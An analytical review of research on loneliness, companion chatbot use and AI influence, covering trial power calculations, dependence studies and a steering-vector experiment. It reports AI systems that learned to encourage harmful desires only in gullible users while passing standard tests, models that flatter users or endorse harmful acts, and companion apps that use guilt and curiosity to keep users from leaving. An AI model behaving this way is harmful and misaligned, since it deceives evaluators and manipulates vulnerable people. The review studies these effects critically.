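A trial has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level when the true effect is about 2.8 times the standard error of the estimate (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for the 80% chance).

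| Quantity estimated | People in each arm | Standard error | Smallest effect the trial can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect, everyone | 1,000 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Effect on lonely people | 200 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| Effect on others | 800 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| Difference between lonely people and others | 200 and 800 | 2.8 | 7.8 |

The trial can therefore detect an average effect of about 3.1 points, but it can detect a difference between lonely people and others only if that difference is about 7.8 points or more. Detecting a difference of 3.1 points would take 12,500 people, 6.25 times as many as in the trial.

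A trial that finds no significant difference may therefore have missed a real one. Suppose the conversation moves lonely people 12.6 points and everyone else 8.6, for an average of 9.4, the same as in the political experiments. Lonely people then move almost 50% more than others, but a trial of 2,000 people would have only about a 30% chance of finding a significant difference. The confidence interval is more informative than whether the result is significant. If the estimated difference were 1 point, the interval would run from about −4.5 to 6.5, so lonely people could still be considerably more susceptible than others or considerably more resistant.

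Testing each group separately and comparing whether the results are significant would also be a mistake. If the true effect were 3 points in both groups and the trial estimated it exactly, the result would be significant for the 1,600 others but not for the 400 lonely people. A reader might conclude that lonely people resist persuasion, when the only difference is that the trial included fewer of them.

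Statistically significant differences can also be overestimates. With a standard error of 2.8 points, an estimate has to reach about 5.5 points to be significant, so if the true difference is 4 points, every significant estimate in the right direction is too large. The South Korean experiment was much smaller and may overstate the link between loneliness and conformity to AI for the same reason.

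Better design can reduce the number of people needed:

- Recruiting equal numbers of lonely people and others would lower the smallest detectable difference from 7.8 points to about 6.3.
- Measuring attitudes before the conversation would help more. If people's answers before and after correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first answer reduces the unexplained standard deviation from 25 to 15, and the smallest detectable difference to about 4.7.
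- Using the full range of loneliness scores, instead of dividing people into two groups, would also help if the effect rises steadily with loneliness.

The same calculation applies to the UK advice trial, where about 1,950 people in the advice groups completed both sessions. If 20% of them were lonely, the trial could have reliably detected a gap of about 7 percentage points between the shares of lonely people and others who followed the advice. To reliably detect a larger effect of personal information on lonely people, the trial would have needed that effect to be about 14 points greater for them than for others, which is more than three times the average effect. So even if the researchers had measured loneliness and found no difference, they could not have ruled out a substantial difference in how lonely people respond to personalised advice.

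The political experiments were large enough to detect much smaller differences. With 77,000 people in two equal arms and the same assumptions, a trial could detect a difference of about 1.3 points. This is only a rough guide, because the real experiments split people among many models and strategies. But with that many people, researchers could detect even a fairly small difference between lonely people and everyone else by adding a three-question loneliness scale.

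## How loneliness affects the use of companion chatbots and dependence on them

In the trials of advice and persuasion, researchers decided how often people talked with an AI system, but outside those trials people decide for themselves. If lonely people talk with chatbots more, or find it harder to stop, AI could influence them more overall even if each conversation influences them no more than it would anyone else.

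### Who turns to chatbots for company

Using AI for company is already fairly common. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 adults who broadly matched the UK population. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. They mostly used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, not dedicated companions. Heavy users of AI were 11 times more likely to have used it in these ways, so many people may start confiding in a chatbot because they already have it open for something else.

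To find out whether loneliness comes before or after chatbot use, researchers have to question the same people more than once. Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* Their two measures of loneliness gave different results. People who increased their social use of chatbots tended to become lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

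The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use and the evidence that chatbot use leads to more loneliness come from different measures, so the two results may not form a cycle. The broader measure was more stable, so people's scores may have changed too little in a year for chatbot use to predict the change. The single question may pick up smaller changes, but one answer can also reflect a bad week. Other events could also produce both results. For example, someone who moves to a new city may feel cut off and start talking to a chatbot, without either causing the other. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

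*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied social isolation instead of loneliness. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and asked about the size of their close social networks. People with smaller networks did not use the chatbots more intensively, but they disclosed more about themselves to the chatbots and were more likely to say that companionship was their main reason for using them. About 12% of all users gave that reason, and the share was about 3 percentage points higher for each standard deviation decrease in network size.

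The link between network size and companionship depends on how researchers measure companionship. Only 12% of users chose companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "companion" to describe their relationship with it. With the second measure, the link was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). The chat histories that 237 users shared showed no link, though that estimate is very uncertain. Isolated users may differ from others more in how they think about their conversations than in what they talk about. Everyone in the survey already used Character.AI, so the results can't show whether isolation leads people to start using chatbots.

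If these studies are right, lonely people talk to companion chatbots modestly more than others do, on average. In the survey of Chinese students, loneliness had a correlation of 0.19 with using chatbots for companionship. Suppose students average 10 such conversations a month, with a standard deviation of 10. Students who are one standard deviation lonelier than average would then have about 12. If each conversation influenced them a sixth less than it influenced other students, the total influence would be about the same. But there could still be a few people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night, and they may matter most.

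Loneliness might also affect which chatbots people choose. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 children aged 11 to 15 and their parents two written conversations between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot told the student that it cared and was proud of them. In the other, it gave similar advice but pointed out that AI doesn't have feelings. The children preferred the affectionate chatbot more often and rated it higher for emotional closeness (3.62 versus 2.83 out of 5) and trust (3.95 versus 3.64).

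Children who preferred the affectionate chatbot had poorer relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the other one or liked both. The children only read the conversations, and a preference on a questionnaire may not carry over to an app they use every day. If it does, unhappy children will tend to end up with the most affectionate chatbots. They would then differ from other children in the kind of chatbot they use as well as in how much they use it.

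### Does using a chatbot lead to more use?

Exposure could feed itself if chatbots make people lonelier and loneliness brings them back. How much this matters depends on the strength of both links. Suppose one extra standard deviation of loneliness adds 0.2 standard deviations of chatbot use, and one extra standard deviation of use adds 0.1 of loneliness. A divorce that makes someone one standard deviation lonelier would then increase their use by 0.2, which would add 0.02 to their loneliness, and so on. Once the cycle settles, the total increase in loneliness is:

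1 / (1 − 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 1.02

The cycle would therefore add only about 2% to the original increase. It would double that increase only if the product of the two links were 0.5, far more than any of the studies here would suggest.

Using a chatbot could also lead to more use without making anyone lonelier. A person may form a habit, become fond of a particular chatbot, or stay longer because its farewell messages discourage leaving.

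In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe their trial at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers asked participants to talk with it for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. People who spent longer with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores.

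However, the researchers did not control how long people talked. Daily use averaged 5.3 minutes but ranged from one minute to almost 28. Someone having a difficult month might have talked longer because they were becoming lonelier, so the longer conversations may not have caused the loneliness. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Emotional dependence was low for most participants, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

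The randomly assigned topics are more informative. People assigned to discuss personal topics finished slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics, so loneliness and dependence don't have to rise together. This comparison adjusts for time spent with the chatbot, which the assigned topics also affected, so it is less reliable than an unadjusted comparison of the groups would be.

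Fang and colleagues also looked at which participants fared worst. People with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were more likely to become lonely, but the researchers did not report that they became more dependent. Older participants, people who had used companion chatbots before, and people whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender were more likely to become dependent. People who trusted the chatbot or saw it as a friend were also more dependent, but the researchers measured those views only at the end. Initial loneliness strongly predicted loneliness four weeks later. But the main analysis adjusted each outcome only for its own starting value, so it did not test whether people who started out lonely became more dependent.

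The trial also suggests that a chatbot may not have to seem human for people to use it for comfort. After adjusting for time spent, text users were more dependent than users of either voice. Software from a companion study by Phang and colleagues detected emotional content in the conversations. The most common signs it found in text users' messages were sharing problems, seeking support and trying to relieve loneliness.

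A larger experiment did include a control group. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a working paper from the economics research network CESifo, in which researchers asked half of 12,365 French adults to have personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days while the other half carried on as normal. The chatbot users enjoyed the conversations, but their loneliness rose compared with the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. An experiment of this size could reliably detect a change of about 0.05 standard deviations, so the increase in loneliness could be real but very small.

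Chatbots may fail to relieve the loneliness that leads people to use them, even if they don't make it worse. In another study that Osmonbekov mentions, first-year university students texted every day with either a chatbot designed as an ideal friend or a random human peer. Only those who texted with a person became less lonely. Students who remain just as lonely have as much reason to keep using the chatbot as they had to start. But the evidence is mixed. Older adults in a New York pilot programme reported less loneliness after using a chatbot, while in the three-week Replika trial, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness compared with word games.

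### Taking chatbots away

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT to give up AI assistants for 14 days, or for one day in the control group. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the control group. Two weeks after the 14 days ended, the difference was 0.16. People who gave up AI for longer also saw more people in person. Some described asking relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have asked a chatbot for, such as help finding a recipe.

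Two weeks after they could use AI again, people in the 14-day group reported spending less time with it than the control group did. This would make sense if regular use maintains a habit that a break can weaken. But usage records, which about half of the participants shared, showed no significant difference between the groups, so the break may have changed people's impression of their use more than the use itself.

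More people also dropped out of the control group (26%, compared with 14%), which could distort the comparison. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the result may not apply to companion chatbots. Someone who gives up a companion might feel lonelier, at least at first. Zhao and colleagues found that the benefit was larger for people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but not for people who used it more each day. They did not compare lonely participants with others in their main analyses.

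The strongest sign that chatbot use leads to more use comes from Character.AI. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the chatbots more intensively at the start still did so at the follow-up. They also used them more for companionship and disclosed more about themselves, even after adjustment for their initial levels of both. People who had initially used the chatbots mainly for companionship went on to use them more intensively.

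This suggests that someone can begin with casual role-play and end up with a companion, whether or not they were lonely at first. But people who wanted companionship at the start were no more likely than others to keep using chatbots, and about a quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using Character.AI. Almost two thirds of the original users did not answer that survey, and they may have differed from those who did.

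Heavier users also spent less time with other people at the second survey. The researchers interpret this as chatbots displacing human company. Since they measured chatbot use and time with people at the same point, it is equally possible that people with less company turned to chatbots to fill the time.

### Varying how hard an AI system tries to bond

These studies do not settle how much depends on the chatbot's behaviour. Kirk and colleagues tested this directly by controlling how much relationship-seeking behaviour an AI system showed. This behaviour included using humour, simulating emotion, claiming lived experience, disclosing more about itself over time and showing personal interest in the user.

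They did this with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of calculation before it produces each piece of a reply. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one of these layers:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ controls how relationship-seeking the model is. At 0, the model behaves as usual. A positive λ makes it more relationship-seeking, and a negative λ makes it colder and more formal.

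To find the right vector, the researchers used about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. They then applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that anyone can download and modify. In a check with 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose from −1 to 1, while its replies remained almost as coherent. Written instructions such as "be friendly" are harder to adjust in small steps, and users can more easily override them in conversation.

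The main trial included 2,028 UK adults, who talked with the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), to either emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one conversation and, about a month later, answered questions again.

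The table compares people who used relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with people who used relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). All ratings range from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations had ended (separation distress) | 6.0 |
| Feeling connected to and understood by the AI | 10.3 |
| Reliance on the AI | 2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
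| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | 11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious and has feelings | 4.9 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

Because the researchers assigned λ at random, these differences are good evidence that the model's behaviour caused the changes. But the comparison is between a warm model and a deliberately cold one, so the differences between a warm model and an ordinary chatbot are probably smaller. Attachment peaked at about λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1, where people seem to have found the model's relationship-seeking excessive. The researchers scored 100 existing models in the same way and estimated that a typical model released in 2025 behaved like their version at λ = 0.28.

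Reliance, the outcome closest to deference, changed little. The measure combined two self-reported statements, about wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and about having used its information or acted on its advice. Only the second is about following the AI. The impression that AI is conscious rose about four times as much as reliance. This fits the study in which people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT did not follow its advice more.

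The topic mattered more for reliance. People who discussed emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher than people who debated policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Part of the gap may arise because discussing a problem such as a quarrel with a boss gives people advice to act on the next morning, whereas a debate about the health service may leave them with nothing to do.

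### Liking the AI less but missing it more

The appeal of relationship-seeking AI faded over the month. In the first conversation, people rated it 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding AI, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Meanwhile, separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and it rose faster with relationship-seeking ones. Kirk and colleagues compare this to patterns in addiction, where people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

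The researchers sorted participants into four groups by whether their liking for the AI and their separation distress rose or fell during the trial. About 23% came to like the AI less but felt more separation distress, which the researchers call signs of dependency formation. Relationship-seeking AI produced this pattern in about one extra person for every 20 who used it instead of relationship-avoiding AI. The difference was about one extra person for every 12 when people who discussed emotional topics with relationship-seeking AI were compared with people who debated policy with relationship-avoiding AI.

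The classification behind the 23% figure uses the direction of each change and ignores its size, so it would include someone who liked the AI slightly less and felt slightly sadder at the end. The figure therefore does not show that 23% of people became dependent in the ordinary sense. Distress rose for about 68% of all participants. Much of the average increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the AI, and some of them may have been sad that the study was ending.

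In the trial, relationship-seeking AI increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future, while a single conversation had no such effect a month later. Relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connectedness (0.05 standard deviations, interval −0.04 to 0.13). People may therefore return because they have come to want the AI's company, even if they are no lonelier than before. But intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour, and the researchers did not track whether people went on to use companions.

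### Whether lonelier people responded more strongly

Kirk and colleagues report that lonelier people were more susceptible to the AI's influence, as were heavy AI users, religious people, racial minorities and people who already liked relationship-seeking AI. This supports the claim about lonely people more directly than most studies do, but that support depends on what "susceptible" means in this study.

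The researchers used two kinds of model. Leaving out the other characteristics and details, they look like this:

outcome = a + g·L + c·C

outcome = a + g·L + c·C + d·(L×C)

L is loneliness, and C is 1 for people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking AI and 0 for everyone else. In the first model, a positive g means that lonelier people gave higher ratings whichever version they used. They might feel sadder than others when the week's conversations end because the AI affects them more, or because they feel sadder when any pleasant routine ends. g doesn't show which explanation is right, and b2 has the same limitation in the model of persuasion.

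The interaction in the second model tests whether companionship had a larger effect on lonelier people. Its coefficient, d, corresponds to b3. The researchers describe the first model as a way to find people who respond more strongly in general, and the second as a test of sensitivity to companionship. The presence of lonely people on the list of susceptible groups is therefore not enough to show that loneliness is a moderator.

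The researchers did not use the UCLA loneliness scale on its own in their models, but combined several questionnaires into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. The social health score drew on both loneliness and a measure of people's social networks, so the "lonelier" participants may partly have been the more isolated ones. Other research suggests that the distinction between loneliness and isolation matters, since Character.AI users with smaller networks disclosed more to chatbots but did not use them more intensively.

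### Attachment, addiction and habit

Researchers disagree about what to call these effects. Psychologists usually use "attachment" for a lasting bond with a particular person whom people turn to for comfort and whose absence upsets them. The steering trial measured attachment mainly by whether people agreed that they felt sad when the week's conversations were over. This may not show attachment in the psychologists' sense, since viewers can feel much the same when a television series ends.

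The trial also measured behaviour by letting people spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end. About 44% did so after a month of conversations, compared with 28% after a single conversation. But people also said goodbye fairly often to the coldest version, perhaps because they were curious how it would reply.

The term "addiction" is harder to justify. Kirk and colleagues note that a higher dose usually deepens an addiction, whereas the most relationship-seeking version of their model put people off. After a month of conversations, they found no clear benefit from relationship-seeking, but they also did not find the serious harm that goes with addiction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, points out that the word games in the Replika trial proved more habit-forming than the chatbot, which makes it hard to describe companion chatbots as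 inherently addictive.

But paid volunteers may differ from people who seek out a companion chatbot, so both terms could fit a small number of users even if they don't fit most people in these trials.

Whether dependence is described as addiction or attachment also matters for understanding influence. Compulsive use would increase a lonely person's exposure to a chatbot without necessarily increasing their deference to it, just as someone addicted to a slot machine keeps going back without trusting it. Attachment could increase both, since people attached to a friend usually care what the friend thinks, but researchers would have to measure deference separately to find out.

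### The missing measure of influence

The long studies measure loneliness, dependence and reliance, but rarely whether a companion changes its user's opinions. The steering trial comes closest to measuring this. Participants in its policy debates rated their support for a position before and after each conversation, and the AI always argued for that position. The trial's main results cover how much people liked and missed the AI, their well-being and their beliefs about AI, but not how much the AI's arguments changed their support for the position.

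Those ratings could show whether people changed their views more when the AI was more relationship-seeking, and whether its arguments became more persuasive over the weeks. Researchers could then add an interaction with loneliness to test whether a growing bond matters more for lonely people. They would also need to count the factual claims in each conversation. A warmer AI might make more small talk and give less evidence, and so persuade people less even if their attachment to it made them more willing to listen.

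## How chatbots behave towards lonely or distressed users

A chatbot can influence one person more than another even if both are equally susceptible and use it equally often, because it may not treat them the same way. If a woman mentions that she has nobody to talk to, the chatbot might agree with her more, correct her less, or suggest that she ring her sister. The model of persuasion used so far leaves this out, because it assumes that everyone with T = 1 has the same conversation. To include it, suppose the strength of the chatbot's influence attempt is 1 for a person of average loneliness and changes by k with each standard deviation:

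shift = (b1 + b3·L) × (1 + k·L)

If b1 is 4, b3 is 0 and k is 0.25, a person of average loneliness moves 4 points and someone one standard deviation lonelier moves 5, even though both would respond the same way to the same words. A chatbot that is more careful with lonely people would have a negative k.

If an experiment lets a chatbot talk freely with each participant, a larger effect among lonely people could come from either k or b3. Researchers can study k separately by sending a model messages that differ only in what they reveal about the user. This method needs no human participants, but it can't show whether the model's replies change anyone's mind.

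### Training on users' approval

A developer could produce such differences without intending to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated training a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a method that was attracting growing interest. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, it replied to simulated users played by another language model, which also rated the replies. Before the next round, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated.

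In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs. The researchers described 2% of these users as gullible or over-dependent on the therapist, and had them reward the chatbot for encouraging the desire. The other 98% were independent and did not reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and give everyone else appropriate advice.

Suppose 98 out of 100 users prefer sound advice, the other 2 prefer encouragement, and each gives one point for the kind of reply they like. A model that gives everyone sound advice earns 98 points, while one that can tell the two groups apart earns all 100. The descriptions did not have to state that a user was gullible, as long as they differed in some way between the two groups.

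This model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy, which is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The test questions did not contain the cues that set off the harmful replies. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent these replies, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data.

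No real person took part in this work. It shows that training a model on user approval can make it behave harmfully towards some users and not others, but not that any company's chatbot does this. The model singled out users by how they rated replies, not by whether they were lonely. For lonely users to be at special risk, they would have to reward harmful encouragement more often than other people, and the model would have to be able to identify them from their messages.

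### Warmer models and sad users

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) provide more direct evidence that a model's accuracy can depend on how the user feels. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, they trained five models from 2024, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to make them more empathetic and informal without changing their content. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with its original version on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

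The original models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 35% of the questions, depending on the model and the subject. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increases given in the paper's abstract are 10 to 30 points, but the average increases for the four subjects ranged from 4.9 points for general knowledge to 8.6 for medicine.

The researchers also added a sentence about the user to each question, for example that the user had been feeling down about everything.

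| What the message added | Extra errors by the warm model, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An emotion (sadness, anger or happiness, combined) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The loss of accuracy from warmth was therefore about 60% larger when users expressed sadness. Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness to the model made no significant difference, and the loss was smaller when users were deferential. The result for closeness matters here because a lonely person may be fond of a chatbot without being sad.

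These figures are differences in error rate between a warm model and its original version, so they do not show that an ordinary model makes more mistakes when its user is sad. Suppose an ordinary model is wrong 20% of the time for each of two users. The warm version would then be wrong about 27% of the time for a user who mentions no feelings and 32% of the time for one who says she is sad. If both believe half of the wrong answers they receive, the first ends up with about 14 false beliefs per 100 questions and the second with about 16, even though they are equally gullible.

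Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused most of the extra errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, accuracy mostly held steady or improved. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could have missed the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

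The users were again simulated, this time with written prompts. Real people may rarely state a feeling, a false belief and a factual question in one message, and newer models may handle such messages better. But a real user can express sadness over many messages, which might have a stronger effect than a single sentence.

A chatbot's warmth could also matter even if it treats lonely users the same as everyone else. The unhappier children in the study by Kim, Xie and Yang preferred an affectionate chatbot. If lonely adults also choose warm chatbots, they will get more wrong answers.

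### Flattery that works on most people

Williams and colleagues assumed that nearly all users reward good advice. Experiments with real people suggest that this is too optimistic. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature. Another model sorted the replies, and the measure was:

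endorsement rate = endorsing replies / (endorsing replies + disapproving replies)

The models sided with the writer on 51% of the forum posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. On the general requests, they endorsed the user's action about 87% of the time, compared with 39% for people. The paper describes the models as affirming users 49% more often than people do, but this gap is in percentage points. On the general requests, the models' rate was more than double people's.

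The earlier preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), found that endorsement of harmful acts varied widely between models, from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3, with GPT-5 at 57%. The tests took place between March and August 2025, so the results do not cover the newest models. The results also exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly disapproved, which made up more than half of every model's answers to the general requests.

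The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in someone else's dispute and read a reply. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the participants' actions as either justified or unjustified.

| Rating from 1 to 7 | Imagined disputes | Real conflict |
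|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 and +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −1.34 and −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 and +0.96 | +0.61 |

Each figure is the difference between people who received sycophantic replies and people who received disapproving ones. The experiments had no neutral adviser, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as agreement, which makes a neutral comparison hard to design.

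Participants rated the flattering version as better and trusted it more. If real users rate chatbots the same way, training on those ratings would encourage sycophancy towards almost everyone instead of a vulnerable 2%. In 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o over concerns about sycophancy.

Neither a friendly, human-like style nor telling people that a person had written the replies changed how far the replies moved their judgements. Participants said they trusted the adviser more when they thought it was human, but it influenced them just as much when they thought it was an AI. As in the research on ChatGPT's factual advice, stated trust was a poor predictor of influence. The results also count against the idea that a reply must seem to come from a mind with feelings to sway someone, even on a personal subject.

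Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible, not only people who are already vulnerable. They tested whether the effects depended on age, gender, race, personality, attitudes to AI, and knowledge and use of AI. People with more positive attitudes to AI responded more strongly in one of the imagined disputes, but not in the discussions of real conflicts. The effects on judgement and on willingness to make amends were also larger among people who saw the adviser as objective, in the experiment that measured this.

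Loneliness was not among the traits tested. The nearest was neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, which made no significant difference, but the questionnaire covered five personality traits with only ten items. The live experiment was also too small to find modest differences. Judging from its margin of error, it could reliably detect a trait's influence only if a one-standard-deviation difference in the trait changed sycophancy's effect on how much people felt in the right by about 0.3 points, almost a third of the average effect. Correcting for the number of traits tested raises that threshold. The results are therefore only weak evidence that sycophancy affects lonely people no more than others, though they are good evidence that it affects people in general.

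Even if a chatbot affects everyone equally, the consequences could be worse for someone who sees few people. As with false political claims, she is less likely to hear another opinion. If she then doesn't apologise after a quarrel, she may lose one of the few relationships she has.

### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

Companion apps sometimes press users to stay when they try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps by having GPT-4o play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then the researchers sent a goodbye and recorded the reply. In their abstract, they call these 1,200 "real farewells", although none came from actual users.

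Two coders judged whether each reply used manipulation to get the user to stay. They found it in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37% across the five apps. They found none in replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation designed for well-being, so companion apps can evidently work without manipulation.

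In their first experiment to measure the effect of manipulative replies, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. Participants could then leave or carry on for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards |
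|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.2 | 16 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.6 | 98 |
| Describes physically holding the user back | 13% | 1.6 | 63 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 1.5 | 55 |
| Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 1.0 | 43 |
| Implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 0.9 | 42 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. All five tactics tested kept people in the conversation longer. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is so large partly because people who received a neutral reply sent almost no further messages. The most effective tactic added about 80 seconds to the conversation.

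When a chatbot hinted that people would miss something by leaving, curiosity explained much of why they stayed. Anger led some people to send a few more messages, but they did not stay much longer. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people continued the conversation. In a sample of people who replied, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, as they might with a person.

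The experiments did not measure loneliness, so they can't show whether lonely people stayed longer than others. The only moderator they tested was the length of the earlier conversation. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes and after 15. A bond that takes months to form might still make a difference, especially to appeals based on guilt. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* predicts that these appeals will work better on more attached users, because a companion that seems distressed makes people feel responsible for it. The paper suggests that adolescents may be particularly vulnerable, as well as older people who have lost relatives or pets, but it doesn't test either prediction.

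The opposite is also possible. The appeal to the chatbot's feelings added the least time, and about a fifth of the people who answered it reacted negatively. In another experiment, participants who read this appeal were more inclined to stop using the app than those who read a neutral reply. Someone who fears rejection might find a needy companion reassuring, or it might remind them of a relationship they were glad to end.

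The audit doesn't show whether the apps treated lonely users differently either, because its artificial users weren't assigned a level of loneliness and the researchers opened new accounts or conversations each time. On the existing evidence, lonely people meet these tactics more often only if they use the apps more. The difference would be small for most of them. A manipulative reply adds about 40 seconds to a conversation on average, weighting the tactics by how common they were in the audit. If 37% of goodbyes receive one, a person who says goodbye 10 times a month spends about 2.5 extra minutes in conversation, and a lonelier person who does so 12 times spends about 3. This assumes that the tactics work as well the twelfth time as the first, but people may learn to ignore them. Very heavy users would face the tactics far more often, though this extra exposure wouldn't necessarily change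 their beliefs.

### Varying loneliness in the test

The method Ibrahim and colleagues used for sadness could also test the effects of loneliness. Researchers would send a current model pairs of messages that were identical except for one sentence. One user might mention having nobody to talk to, and the other having had dinner with friends. Researchers would compare how often the model made mistakes, agreed with false beliefs or encouraged the user to keep talking. A third version, from a sad user with many friends, would show whether the model was reacting to loneliness or only to low mood.

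The comparison should also include helpful differences. A model might correct a lonely user more gently but just as often, encourage her to contact a relative, or refer her to a counsellor. If it gave such advice more often to lonely people, it would influence them more, perhaps to their benefit. Companies' own tests for emotional reliance cover some of this behaviour.

Chatbots are not always cautious, though. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites audits in which companion apps often responded inappropriately to messages about depression, anxiety or self-harm. Those audits concern serious mental health problems, which most lonely people do not have, so we can't infer from them how the same apps would treat a user who is lonely but otherwise well.

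A chatbot can react only to what a user reveals. A lonely man who asks how to descale a kettle gives no sign of his loneliness, unless the chatbot remembers an earlier conversation in which he did. Among Character.AI users, those with smaller social networks disclosed more about themselves, so isolated people may give chatbots more of the cues that change their replies. Tests that use a single sentence would miss cues that build up over many messages.

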